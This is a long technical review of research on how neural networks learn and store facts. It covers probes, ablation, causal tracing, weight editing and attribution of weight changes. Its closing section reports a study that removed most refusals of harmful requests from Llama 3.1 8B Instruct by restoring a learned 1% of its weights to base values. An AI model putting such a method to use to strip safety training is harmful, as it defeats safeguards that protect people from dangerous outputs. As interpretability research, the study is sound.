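The training method also affects how long a network takes to learn, even with the same architecture and the same facts. Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, analyze a simple attention model that learns an answer for every combination of a subject, such as France, and a relation, such as capital. When the number of subjects S is larger than the number of relations R, idealized gradient descent takes about √(S/R) times as long to learn the part of the answer that depends on the subject as the part that depends on the relation. For 64 subjects and 16 relations this predicts a factor of 2, which is close to what they measured. Muon, an optimizer that gives all the directions in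 an update about the same strength, brings the factor close to 1. An idealized version of Adam can learn the subject part first, depending on how vectors represent the tokens.

*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) reports that gradient descent learned the output layer before the attention weights on a language-recognition task. It also proves that a shortcut that takes one training step on the attention weights and then trains the output layer cannot learn that task.

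In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers to memorize random sequences of 100 zeros and ones, which have no pattern to generalize from, by predicting each digit from the ones before it. Halfway through training, they replaced all the sequences with new ones. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time, so the models had learned something about memorizing that did not depend on the original sequences.

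To find out where the old sequences had been stored, they built a hybrid of two versions of a model with one attention layer and an MLP. The attention weights came from the end of training, when the model had forgotten the old sequences, and the MLP weights came from just before the switch. With no further training, the hybrid recalled the old sequences at better than chance. This is good evidence that the MLP stored them and that the later attention weights could still be used to retrieve them.

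Nguyen and colleagues also made a copy of the model every 50 steps, froze its attention and trained only its MLP on new sequences. Later copies learned better, and so did copies whose attention output made it easier for a simple classifier to tell sequences apart. They take this as evidence that better attention speeds up memorization, which is plausible, though each later copy also started with an MLP that had trained for longer. When they set the attention weights to zero throughout training, the model failed to learn the sequences. But an MLP without useful information about the earlier digits could not have recalled a sequence even if it had stored it, so this failure does not show whether the model needs attention to store a sequence or only to recall it.

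Attention helps at a different point in this model than in Zucchet and colleagues' account. In the one-layer model, attention comes before the MLP and improves the *input*, one of the two factors of the MLP's gradient. In the biographies, the late attention comes after the MLPs that store the facts and improves the other factor, the *error signal*.

### Aids that a trained network can lose

A readout that helps learning must be kept after learning ends, because recall still uses it. Other aids to learning can be removed at that point, including one that applies Muon's balancing operation to a network's memory instead of to its updates.

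Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, trained a recurrent network with only about 78,000 weights. The network's memory is a matrix that it adds to as it reads a sequence, instead of attending to earlier tokens. Each sequence contained pairs of keys and values among many irrelevant tokens, and when a key reappeared, the network had to give its value. The irrelevant tokens tend to swamp the memory, leaving a few strong directions and many weak ones. A training aid called an orthogonalized read brings these directions closer to equal strength each time the network reads from the memory.

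Training runs either stayed at chance, with about 3% accuracy, or rose suddenly to 90% or more. With the aid, 9 of 16 runs solved the task in 2,000 steps, against 3 of 16 without it. Adding the aid after training did not enable any of the twelve failed networks at chance to solve the task. Removing it abruptly from the nine successful networks left seven still solving the task, with an average drop of about nine percentage points. The aid therefore helped mainly during training.

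Aquino-Michaels then phased the aid out gradually over the last 30% of training, and 12 of 16 runs could still solve the task without it at the end. When the phase-out began only after a run had escaped, 13 of 16 succeeded, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Runs that kept the aid to the end had the same success rate.

These 12 or 13 successes are not comparable with the original 3, because the phased-out runs also used a constant learning rate instead of one that shrinks over time. That change alone raised the plain network's success rate to 8 of 16. The aid also makes each step about six times slower. Given the same computing time, the plain network succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, compared with 9 of 16 for the aid with its original schedule. The aid helps the network learn, but at this level of difficulty the network can learn without it if given enough time.

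Aquino-Michaels tested whether the benefit of orthogonalizing the memory comes from better gradients alone by separating the forward computation from the gradient computation. One version produced answers from the orthogonalized memory but computed gradients as if the memory were untouched. The other produced answers from the plain memory but used the gradients of the orthogonalized one. Each version solved 0 of 8 runs, so the network needed the two computations to agree. In both versions the gradient belongs to a different function from the one the network computes, and that mismatch may itself do harm, so we can't use this test to attribute the benefit to either computation alone.

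Larger updates did not reproduce the aid's benefit. Quadrupling the learning rate of the weights on the reading path, without the aid, produced only 4 successes in 16. For the weights that form keys and queries, the aid raised the agreement between gradients from independent batches from 0.20 to 0.42.

The failed networks held information in memory that they did not use in their answers. Aquino-Michaels trained a simple linear decoder to recover values from the memory matrix. In networks that were still close to chance, it found the right value about 52% of the time, compared with about 5% when it used the wrong key. The plateau is thus largely a failure to learn how to read the memory. This memory is a recurrent state that the network builds afresh for every sequence, not a set of trained weights, and the pairs in it are ones the network has just seen. Some of the 52% may not depend on training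 the network, because the architecture adds a product of key and value to the memory at every token. The result is evidence that information can be present without a working readout, but it does not locate any fact in the weights.

A transformer can likewise become independent of an aid, or remain dependent on it, and Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, investigated what makes the difference. They added a positional prior to the attention scores of a transformer with two layers and about 35,000 weights. The score between positions i and j was

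query_i · key_j / √d + g·B_ij

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. B is a learned table that depends only on how far apart the positions are, so it can't store which value goes with which key. The gate g controls how much the table counts.

The task was again to recall the value that goes with a key. In ordinary training, where the network learned its own gates, accuracy was 0.772 with the prior in place and 0.095 with the gates set to zero. Yang and colleagues then varied what happened to the prior during training. In every case below, they measured accuracy without it:

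| Use of the prior during training | Accuracy without the prior |
|---|---|
| Never used | 0.091 |
| Used throughout, with learned gates | 0.095 |
| Used throughout, then 2,550 extra steps without it | 0.178 |
| Switched off abruptly at step 600 | 0.097 |
| Switched off abruptly at step 1,050 | 0.293 |
| Held at g = 0.5 for 600 steps, then faded out over 450 | 0.734 |

The network that lost the prior gradually also trained without it until step 3,600. It had 2,550 steps to adapt, as many as the network in the third row, so extra practice without the prior does not explain the difference. A network with 265,000 weights gave almost the same result. Several smooth ways of fading out the prior worked, but a fade in two large jumps reached only 0.212.

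In three runs that Yang and colleagues followed closely, the heads that took over recall differed from run to run. But in all three, the effect of removing the most important head first passed a set threshold at step 1,200, after the prior was gone. The prior had brought the network to a state from which it could learn to work without it, and the final circuit formed from that state.

On this task, a network needs the prior to learn within the given number of steps, but whether it still needs the prior after training depends on how training ended. Ablation gives opposite results for two networks with the same design, even though the prior helped both learn. On another task, predicting the output of a random linear function from examples, ablation misleads in the other direction by making the prior look necessary for learning. Removing the prior after ordinary training roughly doubled the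 loss, from about 0.066 to 0.130, but a network trained without the prior reached 0.072.

All of these training-time interventions used small models and artificial tasks. The networks of Yang and colleagues and of Aquino-Michaels had fewer than 300,000 weights, and a training run in Singh and colleagues' experiments took about seven minutes on a laptop. Even the default model for the biographies is tiny by current standards. Retraining a large language model many times with one part altered would be very expensive, so most of the evidence from larger models comes from removing an aid near the end of training.

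In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) removed the positional embeddings from trained language models of up to 7 billion weights. Most such models mark word order by rotating each token's query and key through angles that depend on its position. The rotations have no trainable weights, so they can't store a fact, but they do affect gradients. In a model without them, a text that repeats a single token produces uniform attention, and the gradients of the query and key matrices are exactly zero. At the start of training, all token embeddings are nearly alike, so real text comes close to this case, and a model without the rotations is slow to develop attention that depends on position.

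Gelberg and colleagues compared three models over 16,000 steps of training. The model without rotations had a higher loss throughout than the one with them. A third model trained with the rotations for 14,000 steps and then without them for 2,000. It caught up with the model that kept them and finished ahead of the one that never had them. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes the training of a 120-billion-parameter model, also treats positional encoding as a temporary aid and schedules its removal before the final, low-learning-rate phase of training.

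This removal needed no gradual fade, so gradual fading is not a general requirement. In Yang and colleagues' recall task, however, extra training after an ordinary run recovered very little. The models, tasks and positional aids all differ, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference matters.

Layer normalization is a training aid that has to be removed gradually. It rescales the numbers in the residual stream before each attention and MLP block, and was originally meant to keep training stable. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the varying scale with a fixed one in GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion weights. Replacing it in every normalization layer at once damaged the model beyond repair. When they changed one layer at a time and trained briefly after each change, the largest model's loss was only about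 0.03 higher than that of a normally fine-tuned copy on text similar to the training text. On a broader collection of text, a handful of unusual sequences raised its average loss enormously. Baroni and colleagues did not train a model from scratch without normalization, so their result shows that a finished model can learn to work without the varying scale, but not how much the original training depended on it.

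## Testing whether a part stores a concept

Training-time interventions show what a network needs to learn. Researchers test which part of a trained network stores a concept by decoding the concept from a part's activations, ablating the part, patching its activations or editing its weights. A component that only reads out the concept can pass most of these tests, and a part that plays no role in recall can pass some versions of them.

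### Decoding with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while the network stays fixed. To test a layer for information about birthplaces, they record its activations at many people's names, train the probe to predict the birth city of some of these people, and check its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy suggests that the activations carry information about the city.

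Even this modest conclusion needs a control. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, notes that probes can decode a good deal from random features, and that a probe may memorize its training data instead of revealing anything about the network. Hewitt and Liang proposed a remedy in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task replaces the true labels with arbitrary ones, which a probe can learn only by memorizing them, and

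selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On one grammatical task, a layer of the early language model ELMo gave about the same accuracy as a random representation but much higher selectivity.

The control can reverse the conclusion drawn from a probe. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes on six models seemed to find the colours of objects, ranking the right answer in their top ten at least 82% of the time. But control probes did as well or better on all six models. For the category a word belongs to, the real probes on two of the models reached at least 93%, while the controls reached at most 20%.

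A selective probe still shows only that the information is in the activations. The late attention head that copies "Shanghai" forward would pass, because its output contains the city. Comparing layers can help. If a probe can decode the city after an MLP but not before it, the MLP may have looked the city up. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) uses probes this way to separate MLPs that look up an athlete's sport from later components that extract it. But an MLP could also produce this result by converting information that was already there into a form the probe can use.

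### Ablation and its controls

Ablation identifies the parts that recall depends on, including the late attention head and any part whose loss damages the model generally, so researchers also check what else the model has lost. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), Chang and colleagues found that removing the neurons identified for one memorized text often affected the model's memory of other texts.

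Altering random parts gives a baseline for general damage, provided they resemble the chosen parts. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons specific to one language and shifted their activations to the average for other languages. As a control, it shifted the same number of random neurons in the same layers by the same relative amount. The control had about 1% of the effect, and it harmed the target language no more than the others. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons matter to the language, although they might only activate knowledge of it stored in other weights.

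Even a matched random baseline needs to be sampled many times. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared discovered sets of attention heads with 20 random sets from the same layers, and with 20 more that also had similar levels of attention to the image. Most of the discovered sets had a larger effect than every random set. One had a larger effect than all the attention-matched sets but not all the layer-matched ones, so comparing it with only one random set could have made it look better than it was.

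### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced to find where a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs:

1. *Clean run.* The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save all its internal states.
2. *Corrupted run.* They add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer, "Seattle".
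3. *Restored run.* They repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean state, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

The effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

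A restored state can raise the probability of "Seattle" even if it contains only the name, because later MLPs can still look up the city. Meng and colleagues therefore restored states while keeping the MLPs at that token fixed at their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. This difference is better evidence than the size of any single effect that the middle MLPs do something essential, but it is still evidence about what they compute rather than what they store.

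The location that tracing finds also depends on the prompt's wording. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found the peak at layer 16 with one prompt, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. The results tended to fall in the same region of the model, so tracing may identify a region but not a specific layer. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, still uses tracing to choose which layers to edit, and treats one model's pattern as a sign of "highly localized factual storage".

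### How a patch can create an effect

Some researchers patch only one direction in a component's activations to try to find exactly where it represents a concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed in a component that normally contributes nothing.

Suppose an MLP has two neurons. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but its outgoing weight is zero. The second is always 0 and has an outgoing weight of 1. The MLP therefore outputs 0 for both landmarks. If we patch the Colosseum's value into the Eiffel Tower run along the diagonal direction, which mixes the two neurons equally, the activations change from (1, 0) to (0, −1) and the output changes from 0 to −1. The patch uses the difference between the landmarks in the first neuron to change the second, which affects the output, although the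 network never uses the two neurons together. Replacing both activations with the Colosseum's gives (−1, 0), and the output stays at 0.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model that had to choose between two names. Patching one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. The reduction was only 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that can't reach the output, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference. They could also find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Random weights store nothing about the task, so a successful patch can't be evidence of storage. They argue that patching the residual stream is safer because everything that earlier layers pass on at that token goes through it.

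### Editing the weights

Patching affects a single run, whereas an edit changes the weights themselves. ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues built on their tracing results, treats an MLP's second matrix W as a lookup table. The key k is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of a name. ROME first finds an output v that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix so that it turns k into v:

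W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C is computed from the keys of ordinary text and keeps the change from disturbing other facts more than necessary.

In the toy matrix, Zhu's key is (1, 1) and Ruiz's is (1, −1). To change Zhu's birthplace from Shanghai, (3, 1), to Cairo, (1, 3), ROME subtracts 1 from both weights in the top row and adds 1 to both in the bottom row. Zhu's output becomes (1, 3), and Ruiz's stays the same.

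The same edit also works in an empty layer. Suppose a later layer receives the same keys but its matrix is all zeros. After the edit, it outputs (−2, 2) for Zhu and (0, 0) for Ruiz. The residual stream already contains (3, 1) from the first matrix, so the total for Zhu is (1, 3), or Cairo. The edit has changed the fact about Zhu and left the fact about Ruiz unchanged, even though this layer stored neither and the first matrix still stores Shanghai.

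On a standard benchmark, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer after 99.8% of ROME's edits. Meng and colleagues also tested for specificity and for *generalization*, meaning that the model still gives the new fact when the prompt is reworded. ROME did well on both. When they edited the late attention instead, the model learned the new statement but failed to generalize to paraphrases. This comparison shows that the site of an edit affects whether the model will use a new fact, but not where the old fact was stored. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

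### Does tracing predict where edits work?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the link between tracing and editing one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already knew, traced each one, and used ROME to write a false answer into various layers. If p is the probability of the false answer, the score for an edit is

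rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

If an edit works best where the old fact is stored, and tracing finds that place, then editing a layer with a large tracing effect should give a high rewrite score. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

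Those percentages need care because the average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues' further experiments are more informative. They added MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. They also changed the goal from writing a false fact to erasing the true one, strengthening it, reproducing the output of the corrupted run, or forcing the right answer from a corrupted input. Across these conditions, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most with forcing the right answer from a corrupted input, the task most like tracing itself. Checks with GPT-2 XL, another dataset and another localization method agreed with the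 main result.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers *could* store a fact and some happen to do so, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They also suggest that tracing shows where activations carry the information, whereas editing shows where to intervene to change the answer. If so, their result doesn't refute tracing, but a successful edit can't confirm a tracing result either. Many studies, including the one that introduced ROME, had used edits for that purpose.

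Makelov and colleagues suggest how an edit could work whether or not the edited layer stores the fact. In GPT-2 XL, they closely reproduced ROME's edits at layers 20 to 35 by changing activations along a single direction. When they removed the part of the direction that had no route to the output, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. Like the toy patch, these edits relied on activations that differ between subjects but normally have no effect.

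Tracing and editing can still agree on average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts and separately measured where edits worked best, in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens and in two ordinary language models. Both methods identified the early and middle MLPs at the last token of the subject. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result, because tracing can find a region where edits generally work well without predicting which layer is best to edit for a particular fact.

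### The best edit at a random location

When an edit fails, a better edit at the same place might still have worked, so Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, set out to compare the best possible edits at different places. Their example was truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method used probes to choose the 16 heads whose activations best separated true from false answers, then pushed those activations towards the ones for true answers. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this worked much better at the chosen heads than at random ones.

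But the method used the same activations to choose the heads and to design the push, which put other heads at a disadvantage. Wang and Veitch instead trained the edit with an objective that raises the probability of a truthful answer relative to a false one. In each layer, it changes the residual stream r to

r_new = r + (a·o) × (sum over heads h of W_h b_h)

where o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the stream. Training sets the vectors a and b, but b_h stays at zero for every head outside the chosen set.

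With this edit, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as training the same kind of edit on all the heads, but 16 random heads often did just as well. Without that comparison, the result for the chosen heads had looked like very strong evidence that they encoded truthfulness. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and found 5 that were each enough on its own. None of the 5 had scored highly with the probe.

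They conclude that a successful edit alone is little or no evidence that a location encodes a behaviour. The trained edit adds something to the model, as ROME does to the empty layer. It also uses more than a single head, because the factor a·o draws on every head in the layer, although the edit writes only to the chosen one. Truthfulness is a broad behaviour, so random locations might do worse when the edit targets a single fact, such as a person's birthplace. The probed heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so the probe may have found something, but not a unique place that controls what the model writes.

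### Single facts and shared capabilities

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, go further and argue that researchers can't localize single facts at all, though they can localize capabilities. Their *fidelity* test asks whether a method finds the same place when the wording changes. They wrote each of 1,000 facts in five ways and applied three methods to GPT-J. Knowledge neurons, which an attribution score based on gradients selects, overlapped by 37.3% between wordings. The top three layers from causal tracing overlapped by 32.7%, and knowledge circuits, which are chains of connected components, by 7.2%. (The paper's introduction matches figures to methods differently, but none exceeds 40%.)

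These figures are low for methods meant to find where a model stores a fact, but they are higher than chance. Two random choices of three layers from GPT-J's 28 would overlap by about 11% on average, and two random choices of about 15 neurons from the hundreds of thousands in its MLPs would hardly overlap. Some of what the methods find persists across wordings, but much of it doesn't.

The *reliability* test repeats each method's own validation with a control. For knowledge neurons, Huang and colleagues compared the chosen neurons with equally many random ones:

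| Change to the neurons | Chosen neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Activation doubled: right answer became more likely | 85.1% of facts | 72.3% of facts |
| Activation set to zero: right answer became less likely | 72.4% of facts | 82.6% of facts |

Setting random neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer more often than setting the chosen neurons to zero. But the table counts tiny and large falls equally, so the chosen neurons could still have had a bigger effect. Edits at other layers worked about as well as edits at the layers picked out by causal tracing. The circuits alone ranked the right answer first for only 12.3% of facts.

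Huang and colleagues then averaged a gradient-based score for each neuron over whole datasets and selected the neurons with extreme scores, which they call capability neurons. In Llama-2-7B, the neurons selected using one half of a set of mathematics problems overlapped by 96.4% with those selected using the other half. In Llama-2-13B, removing the neurons selected with the loosest threshold lowered average accuracy over three datasets from 26.1% to 7.4%, while removing random neurons lowered it to 25.9%.

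The overlap of 96.4% is less impressive than it looks next to the 37.3% for single facts, because averaging over hundreds of examples removes most of the variation between single prompts. Averaging would also give stable results if some neurons had high scores on everything. That can't be the whole explanation, because the neurons for mathematics and for programming overlapped by only about 15%.

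The removal results are hard to interpret as well. The 7-billion-parameter model already had 0% accuracy on the mathematics problems, so removing its mathematics neurons could not lower that score. Removing them did lower accuracy on film reviews by about 37 percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute such effects to shared abilities such as reading comprehension, but general damage to the model would look much the same. When they set the selected neurons' weights to zero and trained everything else, the model still averaged 40.5% after ten passes through the data, compared with 42.1% when they trained only those neurons. Training the selected neurons is efficient, but it is less clear whether they store a capability. The failure of three methods also doesn't prove that no method could localize a fact.

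### Evidence for a storage claim

One way to check a localization method is to choose in advance where a model will store something. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that checking one method against another's results only measures whether the two agree. They taught models invented personal details about groups of people, and let the training on each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then ran several unlearning methods and scored how well the changes picked out the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

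A model can stop giving an answer after changes that barely favour the weights that learned it. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the method that best suppressed email addresses scored only 0.515 for how well its changes targeted those weights. A method that Boglioni and colleagues had given the location of those weights scored 0.915. This second method also leaked the fewest email addresses after further training on other people's details, though the two methods were equally resistant for phone and licence numbers.

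In an ordinary model, where nobody knows the right weights in advance, a claim that a part stores a concept needs several kinds of evidence together. One is evidence that the part is specific to that concept. If a part stores Zhu's birthplace, removing it should leave the model able to recall Ruiz's birthplace and Zhu's employer. Testing only Ruiz's birthplace would not rule out a neuron that merely gives access to the facts about Zhu.

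*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) reports an unusually clear case in a model with a built-in memory divided into separate modules. For a given fact, one module supplied 93–98% of what the model read from memory, and intervening on other modules left recall intact. The model also used the same module when the fact was the second step of a longer question. However, an ordinary transformer lacks these built-in modules.

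The claim also needs a comparison with random locations that are similar enough to make the test hard. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compared a set of heads that copy names with 200 other sets from the same layers, matched on how much they attended to names and how strongly they wrote to the output. The selected heads had an effect of 1.092, while the controls ranged from −0.023 to 0.056. For edits, a fair test compares the best edit at each location, since a weak edit elsewhere can make an ordinary location look special.

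Finally, researchers need to remove candidate parts both one at a time and together. If two MLPs redundantly store Zhu's birthplace, only removing both stops recall. Makelov and colleagues note that normally inactive components can also take over when another is removed. If an attention head reads out what a single MLP stores, removing either one stops recall, and removing both does no further harm. Testing every combination is seldom practical, because 1,024 heads already form 523,776 pairs. Researchers therefore often use gradients to choose which parts to test.

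## Tracing behaviour to weights and to changes in weights

Comparing a network's weights before and after training is another way to choose which parts to test. Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient, times the learning rate, at every step, so the total change is

W_after − W_before = −learning rate × (gradient 1 + gradient 2 + …)

With other optimizers, such as Adam, the total change is still the sum of the updates.

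In the toy example of Zhu and Ruiz, each update in such a record is the direction in weight space that stores one person's birthplace. Suppose all four weights start at zero, the loss is half the squared distance from the right city, and the step size is 0.5. For Zhu, the input is (1, 1) and the error signal is (−3, −1), so one step adds 1.5 to both weights in the top row and 0.5 to both in the bottom row. A step on Ruiz then adds 0.5 and −0.5 to the top row, and 1.5 and −1.5 to the bottom row. The weights are now 2 and 1 in the top row and 2 and −1 in the bottom row, which is the matrix from the first section.

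Someone who saw only the total could not recover the two updates, because the same matrix is also the sum of its left and right columns, and of countless other pairs of outer products. The left column alone gives (2, 2) for both people, which matches neither city. In longer training, later updates can also cancel earlier ones, so a weight may move a long way and end up where it began. The total change therefore shows which weights ended up different, but not what each part of the change is for.

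### Which changes the model uses

In December 2024, Feng and colleagues proposed sorting weight changes by what they do when a model has to reason from a new fact. A model that has learned "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can often work out that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese, although no training sentence said so. This reasoning starts with the new fact and then uses an old one. Other questions reverse the order. For example, the model learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, then has to name the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple.

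Feng and colleagues call the components that store the new fact as a weight change *informative*. Together with the upstream and downstream components that query and process the fact, these form an *extractive structure*. Let R be the log probability of the right answer. Each role has its own score:

- *Informative:* the rise in R when one component of the original model gets its fine-tuned weights and everything else stays the same.
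- *Downstream:* the rise in R when a component keeps its original weights but processes the input it would receive in the fine-tuned model.
- *Upstream:* the extra harm from replacing a component's output with its average when the later layers have their fine-tuned weights, compared with the harm when they have their original ones.

Measuring these effects exactly would take at least one run per component, so Feng and colleagues estimated them with gradients. For the informative score, the estimate is

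(gradient of R with respect to the component's weights) · (fine-tuned weights − original weights)

This score avoids one weakness of multiplying a weight by its gradient. It uses the gradient of the original model, which cannot yet answer the question, so the gradient has not vanished. If fine-tuning were one small step of gradient descent, the score would be the learning rate times the dot product of the gradients for the new fact and the question. It would be high where learning the fact also moves the weights towards answering the question.

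The estimates for OLMo-7b, the main model, pointed to different places for the two kinds of question. When the new fact was the first step, the informative components were mostly MLPs in the first 24 layers, at the tokens of the name. When it was the second step, they were mostly MLPs in the last 8 layers, at the end of the question. Feng and colleagues tested this by holding one group of layers at its original weights, either by resetting it after fine-tuning or by freezing it throughout. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the options, where 0 is best:

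| Layers at original weights | New fact first: fact | New fact first: question | New fact second: fact | New fact second: question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24, reset afterwards | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8, reset afterwards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| First 24, frozen throughout | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8, frozen throughout | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
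| All | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

Either group of layers could learn the facts perfectly on its own, but each group supported only one kind of reasoning. When the first 24 layers were frozen, the model could say where John Doe lived but was poor at naming the language spoken there. Hase and colleagues found that edits work in many layers, but the choice of layer does matter for reasoning with a fact, though it may not matter for repeating it. Feng and colleagues recommend editing a fact at every layer for this reason.

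### Learning to read what training wrote

A stored fact is useful only if other components can read it. Feng and colleagues suggest that models learn to read stored facts when they are trained on the implications of facts they have already learned. If so, the order of training data should matter. The researchers invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and paired 20 cities with 20 animals. If Tokyo was paired with the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained the model on facts and implications for 80 names, then on facts alone for 20 new names, and tested it on the implications for the new names.

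The model learned the training sentences in every order. It also generalized to the new names when the facts came first or were mixed with the implications, but much less when the implications came first. Order also had an effect in Llama 3-8b, Gemma 2-9b and Qwen 2-7b. The implications-first model still generalized a little, which the explanation doesn't account for.

They also tried to move the learned reading ability from one model to another. They took a model that already knew the facts, trained it on the implications, and recorded the resulting weight change. Then they added that change to a model that had learned different cities for the same 80 people. The average rank of the implications of the *new* cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with only 8.38 when the weight change came from a model that had learned the implications without the facts. The transferred change therefore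 did more than supply memorized answers, although it included some, since the average rank of the old cities' implications also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30.

The transferred change acts as a readout for John Doe's city, but it must also contain the information that Tokyo goes with the tiger, so it stores that fact. Whether a component counts as a store or a readout therefore depends on which fact the researcher is asking about.

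### A ranking learned by intervention

The informative score adds one component's change at a time, so it can miss changes that only work together. Arora, Acharya and colleagues instead learn a ranking of all components while intervening on many at once (*Matryoshka Attribution*, September 2026).

Every component has a score, and all scores start at zero. At each training step, the method draws a random budget k and gives each component a mask value

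mask = σ(score + c)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is whatever constant makes the mask values add up to k. A component with a mask of 1 keeps its own activation, and one with a mask of 0 takes its activation from a run on a different input. Values in between give a mixture. The method then measures how well the model still produces the right output and updates the scores by gradient descent.

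With three components whose scores are 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask rises as the budget grows, so the components chosen for a small budget are also chosen for a larger one. One training run therefore ranks the components for every budget.

The method is closely related to integrated gradients. All scores start equal, so every component is the same fraction of the way between its activations on the two inputs, and drawing different budgets amounts to sampling points along the path between them. Arora and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a mean-subtracted version of integrated gradients. Further steps differ because the method then computes gradients in models where the components that matter are already more intact than the others.

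On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of methods for finding the components behind a behaviour, the new method scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the rest, and measures how strongly the model still prefers the right answer, with the full model's preference counting as 1. It repeats this for sets of different sizes, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. A method whose sets matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected components favoured the right answer more strongly than the whole model did, probably because the method left out components that favour other answers. The score is impressive for finding components that favour an answer, but it doesn't measure how completely they account for what the model does.

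Arora and colleagues recognized that this score has no upper limit and rewards large sets. They also measured how often small sets still rank the right answer above the alternative. By that measure, their method sometimes did better than integrated gradients and sometimes slightly worse.

### Removing refusals with 1% of the weights

The same method can rank weight changes. Instead of mixing activations from two inputs, it mixes the weights of two versions of a model:

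mixed weights = one version + mask × (other version − first version)

Arora and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and to the base model it came from. They trained the mask with reinforcement learning, using a judge model that rewarded helpful answers to harmful requests. The mask ranked whole rows of the weight matrices instead of single weights. Restoring the top 1% of the weights to their base values removed most refusals and left other abilities nearly unchanged:

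| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Helpfulness on harmful requests | School mathematics | Following instructions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 2.6 | 81.0 | 74.7 | 69.1 |
| 1% restored, learned ranking | 84.0 | 79.5 | 71.7 | 69.5 |
| 1% restored, gradient ranking | 59.5 | 76.5 | 47.5 | 67.8 |
| Base model with a helpful prompt | 52.7 | 4.0 | 27.5 | 67.6 |

The gradient ranking comes from expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path. Arora and colleagues gave it the same objective as the learned ranking. The first column favours the learned ranking, which they trained against the same judge, though on other prompts. On a separate benchmark of harmful requests, the two methods scored close together, at 99.3 and 95.8, compared with 27.1 for the untouched model. The more important difference is that the gradient ranking did much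 more damage to instruction following, evidently because its 1% included weights that the model needs for other things.

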